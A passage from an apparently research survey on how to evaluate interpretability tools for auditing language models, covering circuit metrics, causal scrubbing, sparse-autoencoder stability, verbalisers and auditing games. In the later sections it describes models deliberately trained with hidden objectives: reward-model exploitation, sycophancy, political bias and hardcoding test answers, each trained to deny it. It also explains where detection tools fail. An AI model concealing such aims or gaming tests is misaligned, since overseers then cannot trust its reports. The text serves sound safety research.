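In the last formula, s(S, B) is the average intervention effect on the target behaviour, and the sum runs over the target and a set of control behaviours. Specificity is high when ablating S damages the target behaviour but has little effect on the controls.

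To continue the invented example, suppose a behaviour scores 4.0 in the intact model, 1.0 with the circuit ablated and 3.2 with only the circuit active. Necessity is 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75, and sufficiency is 3.2/4.0 = 0.8. The two values can differ. The score of 1.0 remaining after ablation comes from outside the circuit, perhaps from backup parts that do the same job. If ablating the circuit also lowers two control behaviours by 0.5 each, specificity is 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.

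These ratios are easy to misread when a model without the ability would still score above zero. Suppose a model always chooses the right one of two answers. If an ablation reduces it to guessing, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% and necessity is only 0.5, although the model has lost the ability completely. An empty circuit would also score 0.5 for sufficiency. Evaluators can avoid this by subtracting the chance level from each score before calculating the ratios.

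Barez and colleagues report that real circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### Causal scrubbing and the explanation that names everything

The metrics so far test which parts of a model matter, but an explanation usually also includes a claim about what each part does. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a test for such claims that gives the whole explanation one score. The researcher draws one diagram of the model's actual computation and a simpler one of what that computation means, then states which parts correspond. These correspondences imply that some activations are interchangeable.

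Redwood gives the example of a small network that should answer yes if either of its first two input numbers is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, running the network on one input with A's activation from the other should not hurt performance. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, makes all such swaps at once using randomly chosen inputs, and measures how well the network performs. On Redwood's scale for one of its tests, 100% is the loss of the normal model and 0% is the loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled.

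Redwood replaces a model's activations with activations from other real inputs, because replacing them with zeros or averages can put the model into states it never normally enters. Activations from real inputs stay within their usual range of values and lose only their connection to the current input.

Redwood tested three claims about a small model that checks whether brackets balance. One pair of claims scored 88%, another pair scored 84%, and all three together scored 72%. Redwood also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". Their first hypothesis scored 35%. They raised this to 86%, largely by revising the hypothesis to let information flow through more of the model.

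The score therefore tends to be higher for hypotheses that rule out less. At the extreme, a researcher could claim that every detail of the model matters. This hypothesis permits no swap that would change anything, so performance stays the same and the score is 100%. Hubinger made this objection in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, writing that causal scrubbing guarantees that an explanation is sufficient but not that it is necessary. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the related point that a complete record of a network's calculation on an input is always available and proves what the output will be, but is neither concise nor illuminating.

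More specific hypotheses can also pass the test when they are wrong. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part of the model detects. The test can also give too high a score to an explanation that leaves out parts that restrain the mechanism it describes.

Even scores obtained honestly are hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote some months later that he did not really know what the numbers meant. *interpretability science*, a set of notes on the method, relays a warning that the percentage means little as a fraction, and recommends comparing it with a reference distribution. Shlegeris has since concluded that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. He would instead judge methods by how well they work on practical tasks, as researchers do when they test tools on models with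 known flaws.

### Exposing an explanation that is too large

The necessity score does not rule out the whole-model explanation. Ablating the entire model destroys the behaviour, so necessity is 1, and keeping the entire model preserves it, so sufficiency is also 1. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of parts of the same size, but this does not help here, because the only set as large as the whole model is the model itself.

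Specificity exposes the trick. Suppose that the target and the two controls in the invented example each score 4.0, and that ablating the whole model takes all three to zero. Specificity is then 4 / (4 + 4 + 4), or 0.33, compared with 0.75 for the real circuit. The score also depends on how many controls the evaluator includes. The whole model would score 0.5 with one such control and 0.1 with nine. A specificity score therefore means little without a list of the controls, and someone other than the developer should choose them.

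A more direct remedy is to remove parts of the explanation one at a time. If removing a part makes no difference, that part did not belong in the explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four versions of the requirement that an explanation have no unnecessary parts, differing in strength, and illustrates them with a toy network of six parts that receives two bits and outputs the second. One part supplies the right answer by itself, one always outputs zero, and the other four cancel each other out.

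| Requirement | What must be true of a circuit that reproduces the behaviour | Would the whole toy network pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single part breaks it | Yes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | No |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | No |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit reproduces the behaviour | No |

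The weakest requirement doesn't rule out the trick, because almost any network has at least one part it needs. Local minimality does rule it out, because the part that always outputs zero can be removed. But local minimality still allows a three-part circuit in which one part computes the answer and the other two cancel each other out. Subset-minimality rules out that circuit, but it allows both the single part that gives the answer and a different pair that computes it indirectly, so several explanations can pass the same test.

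Stricter tests require more checks. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of parts for a quasi-minimal circuit, but with the square of that number for a locally minimal one. For 1,000 parts, that means roughly ten checks versus a million. Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on image models, and nobody has shown that such guarantees are computationally feasible for a frontier language model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses less demanding statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves a behaviour, localises it and is minimal, and applies them to six published circuits.

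A circuit that lists both a dangerous mechanism and its backup may fail the minimality test, because removing either one alone doesn't change the model's behaviour. But a developer who reports and disables only the main mechanism would leave the backup running. The necessity score catches this omission, so an evaluator needs both tests.

Redwood tried to build similar pressure into causal scrubbing itself. According to a reply to Hubinger's post, its researchers experimented with penalising larger explanations and with an adversary that adds back parts labelled unimportant in the explanation. The explanation fails if adding those parts changes the result much.

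### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Another way to penalise a bloated explanation is to measure how much calculation it saves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this with 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) proves exactly how accurate it is and requires no understanding. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove a similar guarantee with far less calculation.

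The researchers found that the models give much more weight to larger numbers and copy the most heavily weighted one to the output, almost regardless of order. A proof based on this finding can skip most orderings and treat many small numbers as a single case. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the proof has to allow for the most harmful values that part could take, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

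| Proof | Calculation steps | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| Use the model's overall structure | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

The top row is the whole-model explanation, which has a perfect guarantee and the longest proof. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. For some proofs of the same length, the guarantee was also tighter on models that fitted the simplified account more closely. This suggests that the method measures faithfulness as well as brevity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to score any mechanistic explanation, using the guarantee as the measure of accuracy and the proof's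 length as the measure of simplicity.

The table also shows that an incomplete explanation weakens the guarantee. The shortest proof guarantees only 70% accuracy for models that are right 99.9% of the time, mainly because small unexplained errors add up. A proof must assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel in practice. Some versions of the short proof guaranteed only about 0.0003% accuracy, which is a valid bound but too low to be useful.

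Later work has extended the approach without solving this problem. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a follow-up on networks that learn group operations, such as addition on a clock face. In that study, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for the same length of proof. Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. The paper outlines how to derive them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, this method gave meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model.

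Part of the error arises because the proof treats features separately when several act on the same neuron at once. The researchers trained crosscoders that concentrate each neuron's input in one feature. When only the strongest feature at each neuron was kept, these crosscoders retained about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for ordinary ones. The researchers say the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

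Proofs also require an exact definition of success, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for "does not deceive the user". For now, proof length is a good standard for research on small models, but a regulator could not ask a frontier developer to meet it.

### When a better score belongs to a worse circuit

Developers and evaluators often have to choose between circuits of the same size, which minimality can't distinguish. They usually choose the one with the higher faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit's outputs match the full model's when everything outside the circuit has been replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether choosing this way picks the circuit that better reproduces the model's behaviour.

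They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, then used 100 new prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For one task, comparing years, they instead measured whether the circuit's answer was correct. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

One suite of tasks came from four published circuits in small language models, including the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The other, InterpBench, contained ten artificial models whose mechanisms are known. The researchers first made rival circuits by swapping out parts of the known ones. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with ones from other prompts, the faithfulness score misordered 4.4–7.8% of pairs in the four language-model tasks and 0.7–16.3% in the artificial models. These errors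 came from the score itself, since no search algorithm was involved.

They then compared circuits found by four automated methods. ACDC removes connections while checking that the behaviour remains, EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, EAP-IG refines those estimates, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows the percentage of pairs misranked under three choices of replacement value.

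| Circuits compared | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, language models | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG, language models | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC, language models | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, language models | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| All methods, language models | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| All methods, artificial models | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

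When the replacements were zeros, the score was only slightly better than chance on the language models, since guessing would misrank about half the pairs. Changing the scoring formula did not help much. Two alternative formulas misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the language-model pairs when the replacements came from other prompts.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals makes the parts work under unfamiliar conditions. A circuit can score well because it works well under those conditions. To test this explanation, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per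 pair, so the result shows only that at least one usually works, but it is still good evidence that the replacements contributed to the errors.

The errors were often small. With replacements from other prompts, choosing the misranked circuit from an automated method lowered performance on the language-model tasks by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Replacing activations with zeros may have produced poor results partly because of the test itself, since the researchers always measured performance on the new prompts with activations from other prompts. Their benchmark for the better circuit is also imperfect because, as they acknowledge, a circuit can match the full model's answers without using the same mechanism. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a small difference in faithfulness between two circuits, and should require the developer to report the result under more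 than one kind of replacement.

### Stability

An explanation should not depend on an accident of how researchers obtained it. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to different features. To measure cross-seed agreement, an evaluator trains K autoencoders and averages the similarity of every pair of results:

agreement = [1 / K(K − 1)] × Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), over all i ≠ j

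Fᵢ is the set of features from seed i, and Align measures how similar two sets are. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking whether findings still hold after small changes to the training settings and rewordings of the prompts.

Agreement between seeds can be low. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximise overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one. The share was 42% for autoencoders with about 32,000 features on a model with 160 million weights, and 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama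 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given autoencoder appeared in none of the others.

The size of the autoencoder greatly affects the agreement. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) repeated the test with only 15 features and matched 93.3% of them. A developer could therefore raise the agreement by using a smaller autoencoder, which describes the model more coarsely.

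Low agreement does not mean that the features are noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small older language model. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features occupied much the same region of the activations in every run, but each run divided that region differently. This supports Paulo and Belrose's view that an autoencoder provides one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the model's true features.

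For safety, the unstable features deserve more attention than their average effect suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features are active less often and tend to respond to surface details such as particular fragments of words. A backdoor triggered by a secret string might look similar. If a feature appears in 30% of runs, a developer who trains one autoencoder has a 70% chance of missing it, and one who trains five still has a 17% chance. A developer who reports finding no feature for some dangerous behaviour should therefore state how many seeds it used.

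Some methods can improve stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders from the most stable ones, with no apparent loss of accuracy. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training method improved agreement between seeds on the model Gemma 2 2B. However, some studies count features above a similarity threshold, while others average the similarities. *Position* (2025) proposes a standard score based on the average similarity of matched features, which would at least make the numbers comparable.

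### Human interpretability

Someone eventually has to use the explanation. Barez and colleagues measure explanation utility by asking people to predict what the model will do on new prompts:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation's utility is 0.15. Evaluators can apply the same subtraction to how often people fix a fault with and without the explanation. They can also check whether different people understand an explanation the same way.

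Such studies are slow and expensive, and the results depend on who takes part. An explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may confuse a doctor, or the reverse. People can predict a model's answers well without understanding its mechanism, so a better comparison group would see examples of those answers instead of nothing.

A readable explanation is not necessarily a sound one. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature that an automatic system labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature would be active, but the feature's counterpart in a second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders gave plausible descriptions even for models with random, untrained weights. Evaluators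 should therefore establish that an explanation is causally valid before giving it any credit for clarity.

### The five-step protocol and its limits

Barez and colleagues combine the dimensions into a protocol:

1. Define the scope: the model, the layers, the behaviour, and tests with clear criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, individual neurons or, where labelled examples exist, a probe.
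3. Apply the method several times with different seeds, settings and training details.
4. Compute metrics for all five dimensions.
5. Report all five, including failures, behaviour left unexplained and comparisons with the baselines.

They acknowledge that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones and that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, so whoever makes the release decision would have to set them. They also warn that running the whole framework could take too many resources for large studies, with human testing a particular bottleneck. Results also depend on the task, so a method that explains how a model recalls facts may do badly on reasoning. They offer the framework as a starting point for standardisation.

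The protocol leaves the developer too much freedom for a release requirement. The developer could choose the replacement values, the control behaviours and the size of the autoencoder after seeing which gave the best scores. An outside evaluator should set these in the first step. The evaluator should also add a test of minimality, because none of Barez and colleagues' metrics directly measures the size of an explanation.

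Even with the choices fixed in advance, the metrics wouldn't be evidence about the worst case. Apart from the human tests, nearly all of them average over a chosen set of prompts or texts, so an explanation can score well and still be wrong about the one prompt that triggers a dangerous action. Hubinger raised this problem for causal scrubbing, which also needs a set of inputs. He thought using the model's entire training data would help a lot, but doubted that a good average, even over all that data, would be enough.

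## Testing the tools on models whose flaws are known

A good score on these metrics doesn't show that a tool would find a flaw nobody was looking for. To learn that, researchers have to try the tool on a model whose flaw they already know. A new frontier model can't serve this purpose, because nobody can tell when the tool is wrong about the questions it is used to answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that system cards, the reports developers publish on their tests of a model at release, use interpretability tools on questions that nothing else can settle, such as whether the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

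Researchers can test the tools on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key. They can also run an auditing game, in which investigators look for a planted flaw without knowing what it is.

### Benchmarks with an answer key

To build a circuit into a model, researchers start from a short program and assign each of its steps to particular parts of a small network. They train the network to give the program's answers, and to react as the program would when they replace one part's activations with those from another input. Suppose the program counts the brackets in a text and checks whether the count is even. Copying the counting part's activations from a text with three brackets into a run on a text with four should change the answer from yes to no. The training also penalises effects on the output from parts outside the circuit. The researchers can then run a circuit-finding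 tool on the network and compare the tool's list of parts with the true one. The InterpBench models, on which Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness scores, were trained this way. They are small and tidy by design, so success on them is a minimum qualification for a tool.

Other benchmarks use ordinary language models and test whether a tool can find the part of the activations that controls one property. Barez and colleagues list RAVEL, MIB and AxBench among them. In RAVEL, a good edit changes which country the model says a city is in without changing its other answers about the city. Researchers have used such tests to compare sparse autoencoders with much simpler methods, such as difference-in-means, which takes the average activations on texts that have a property and subtracts the average on texts that lack it.

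Simple methods have often outperformed sparse autoencoders. On AxBench in 2025, prompting was better at steering models, and difference-in-means was better at detecting concepts. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes recognised harmful requests in unfamiliar conditions better than probes restricted to autoencoder features, and lowered the priority of its autoencoder research. These results give good reason to require a simple baseline beside any internal measurement. However, a probe or a difference-in-means direction can only detect a property that someone has already named and labelled. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model needs a tool that can suggest possibilities, and benchmarks like AxBench don't test whether a tool can do this.

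### The first large auditing game

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made one that pursued high scores from its reward model, the system that grades answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim, not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

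Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the flaw was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This is evidence that deeper access helps, but four teams are a small sample. The successful teams could search the training data as well as study the model's internals, so the result does not show how much interpretability contributed.

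Later work on the same model separates the two better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave automated investigators a new kind of activation verbaliser. These investigators found the root cause of the misbehaviour more often than investigators with baseline tools, and they could find it without the training data.

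Human teams are a poor basis for a standard test. They are hard to recruit and can't retake it once they know the answer, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*.

### AuditBench and its detection rates

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts each investigation afresh. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include deferring to users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

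The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One version of the model learned from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other learned from 40,000 invented documents that described evaluators discovering the behaviour in the model. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder method that showed it only answers that didn't admit the behaviour or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Across the 14 behaviours, this gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

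The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers added one tool at a time, doing 16 runs for each tool on each model. At the end of each run, the investigator listed ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
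| Making the model write the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

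The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or edit activations helped only on some models. Among models given the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. On models given the stronger training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model.

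The way the researchers planted a flaw mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On that type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest type could report a detection rate that is a poor guide to harder cases. A rule that requires detection rates should specify several ways of planting the flaw, and someone other than the developer should make the models.

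The success rates are also generous, because the agent had ten guesses and lost nothing for wrong ones. If a tool made the agent suspect every model of sabotage, the false alarms would not lower its score. Anyone relying on a tool therefore also needs to know how often it raises an alarm on a model without a planted flaw. Even this rate would be an imperfect measure, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove quirks that the original Llama model already had, and an investigator might correctly report one of those.

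### Tools that work alone but don't help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent by checking whether a tool's output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to raise the agent's success rate, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent had good evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion as a tool, the agent never used it.

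Some tools also drew the agent away from methods that would have worked. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as when it had chat alone, and in half of the runs with summaries it used those questions to pursue ideas from them. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up the false confessions.

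But internal evidence can make a large difference in a particular case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users brought up specific legislation. On the easiest version of the model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, after seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a verbaliser that answers questions about activations. Two of the prompting tools did slightly better, with 15.

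The gap may shrink with better investigators, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best current models. Until someone shows that it has shrunk, a regulator should ask for the success rate of the tool together with the people or agent who will use it in the audit, because a score for the tool's output alone can be much too optimistic.

### Verbalisers that answer from the prompt

A verbaliser's description may be correct yet reveal nothing about what the model itself knows or intends. Activations retain much of the text that the model has just read, so a verbaliser could recover that text and answer from it, as anyone with the prompt could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this problem text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles*.

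*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalisers work, such as which currency a country uses. An ordinary language model answered these questions from the original text, without the activations. With Llama 3, this text-only baseline averaged 64% accuracy, the same as LIT, a verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations. With Ministral, the baseline scored 68% and LIT 61%. These questions therefore couldn't show that the verbaliser had learned anything from the activations beyond what was in the text.

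Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for this to happen. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama 3's activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary language model. This two-step method did at least as well as LIT in four of six categories. On currencies, for instance, it scored 82% and LIT scored 79%.

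In their most telling experiment, they trained a target model on biographies of invented people, which contained facts the verbaliser had not been trained on. When the facts matched the associations that a person's name suggests, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, it was right 3% of the time, and when both the people and the facts were fantasy, it was never right. A separate check confirmed that the target model had learned the fantasy facts. On the shuffled biographies, the verbaliser's answers fitted the original associations better than the facts in the target model, so they were apparently guesses based on the names.

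The researchers also reversed the arrangement by teaching the fantasy facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, because the activations could not contain the answers. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the kind of fact. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, but even a lucky guess used a value from the verbaliser's own training.

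All these experiments used models with about 8 billion weights and verbalisers that are now old. Bauer and colleagues tried to train a better verbaliser. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the verbaliser to answer questions about the second half from the activations of the first. They chose questions that the text of the first half would not easily answer. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and say the verbaliser still hallucinates frequently.

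A verbaliser also doesn't indicate how sure it is. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating its confidence on models with a planted secret word. Having the verbaliser score each possible word worked best when the auditor could list the words in advance. When the verbaliser had to answer freely, the best guide was how often twenty answers agreed. Bauer and colleagues used a similar method on secret words, keeping an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the method gave an answer for only 19.4% of the items.

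That trade-off may be acceptable to an auditor who needs a few reliable leads. But agreement measures only consistency, and a verbaliser that guesses a person's country from their name might give the same wrong answer ten times. Auditors should therefore combine repeated sampling with the text-only baseline that Li and colleagues used.

### Why accurate reconstruction does not make a description true

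The verbalisers in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study learn in a different way. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is its description and R(V(h)) is the activation rebuilt from that description. After an initial stage in which the models learn from text summaries, the method needs no labelled answers. The finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

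Their descriptions nonetheless contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the general theme is usually right but the details are often wrong. A description of a text about a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king whom the text never mentions. In their experiments, the rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even though removing a false statement damaged the reconstruction less than removing a true one.

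In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that between 76% and 93% of the statements produced by four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For a text that gave a singer's real name, one description offered three different names, all wrong. The descriptions were still informative, since a reader who saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on three models, a combined index of unsupported statements and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved.

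Their figures count statements the text doesn't support, which aren't necessarily false statements about the model's thinking. A correct remark about what the model was planning would count as unsupported if the text didn't contain it. Still, an auditor who finds most of the checkable statements unreliable has little reason to trust the ones that can't be checked.

This happens because of what the training rewards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that false statements close to the subject help reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if training rewards closeness to the subject and favours truth only because true statements tend to be closest. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that people will understand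 a description correctly. For example, the first model could swap the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and the second could swap them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a human reader would learn the opposite of the truth.

Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight close rivals with one or two details wrong. A second language model read the autoencoder's description and had to pick out the true account. Since the wording of the accounts might give the answer away, Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions of unrelated conversations and calculated

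gain = (score − score with unrelated descriptions) / (1 − score with unrelated descriptions)

A gain of 1 means the reader always ranks the true account first, and 0 means the description added nothing. The gain was 0.12 with the autoencoder for Qwen and about 0.25 with the one for Gemma. A reader given the conversation itself gained between 0.92 and 1. When the reader had the easier task of identifying which conversation a description came from, the gains for Qwen were 0.58 to 0.74.

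Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's choice in a multiple-choice test, because an auditor cannot tell this by reading the conversation. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations. The autoencoders' descriptions were more readable, but they never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little of its influence from them.

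Lek and colleagues propose a partial remedy that rewards descriptions for narrowing down the range of activations they could refer to. This limited the growth in unsupported statements and kept most of the gain in usefulness. For now, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to statements that recur across neighbouring words, and using other methods to confirm anything important.

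### From planted flaws to natural ones

Every detection rate so far comes from flaws that researchers deliberately put into models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that these flaws may be easier to find, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and recognisable part of a model. A flaw that arises naturally in ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model.

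Karvonen and colleagues directly tested whether results on planted behaviour carry over to natural behaviour. They collected ordinary models' responses to tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a piece of code that produces random numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. To find the cause, the investigator renamed the code's two parameters in the prompt from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The error then occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused it.

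Each such experiment yields a claim known to be true or false, for example that renaming the parameters would change the behaviour. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the claims, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

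None of the three tools improved predictions on either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings. Yet all three kinds of tool had helped investigators in earlier auditing games.

This is probably because a planted flaw stands out. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, that word shows up in the activations even when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor can look for words unrelated to the conversation. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools usually reported both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the claims that turned out to be true.

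This is the best available evidence that success on planted flaws may not carry over, but it doesn't show whether that is true of the flaws that worry regulators most. A change of prompt could switch the behaviours in the experiment on or off, and a careful reader of the conversation could often guess the cause. A hidden aim acquired in training would not be visible in the prompt. It might stand out in the activations, as a planted secret does, or it might be too diffuse to notice. The experiment also excluded tools that edit activations, because using them would have come close to running the test itself.

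The tools have had a few successes with flaws that arose naturally. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues reply that in this and three other published cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the tool was necessary, but the tool may still have been useful, because an investigator with several plausible guesses has to decide which to pursue.

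Failure on planted flaws is more informative than success. If a tool misses flaws that researchers planted in a simple way, nobody should rely on it to find subtler ones. Success shows only that the tool can find flaws that leave the kind of trace planting leaves. Failure on the hardest AuditBench models is an exception, because those models were specially trained to conceal their flaws and a naturally flawed model might not be. Before relying on a tool, a developer should therefore also test it on natural behaviours with known causes, as Karvonen and colleagues did, and report whether it did better than a reader who had only the conversation.

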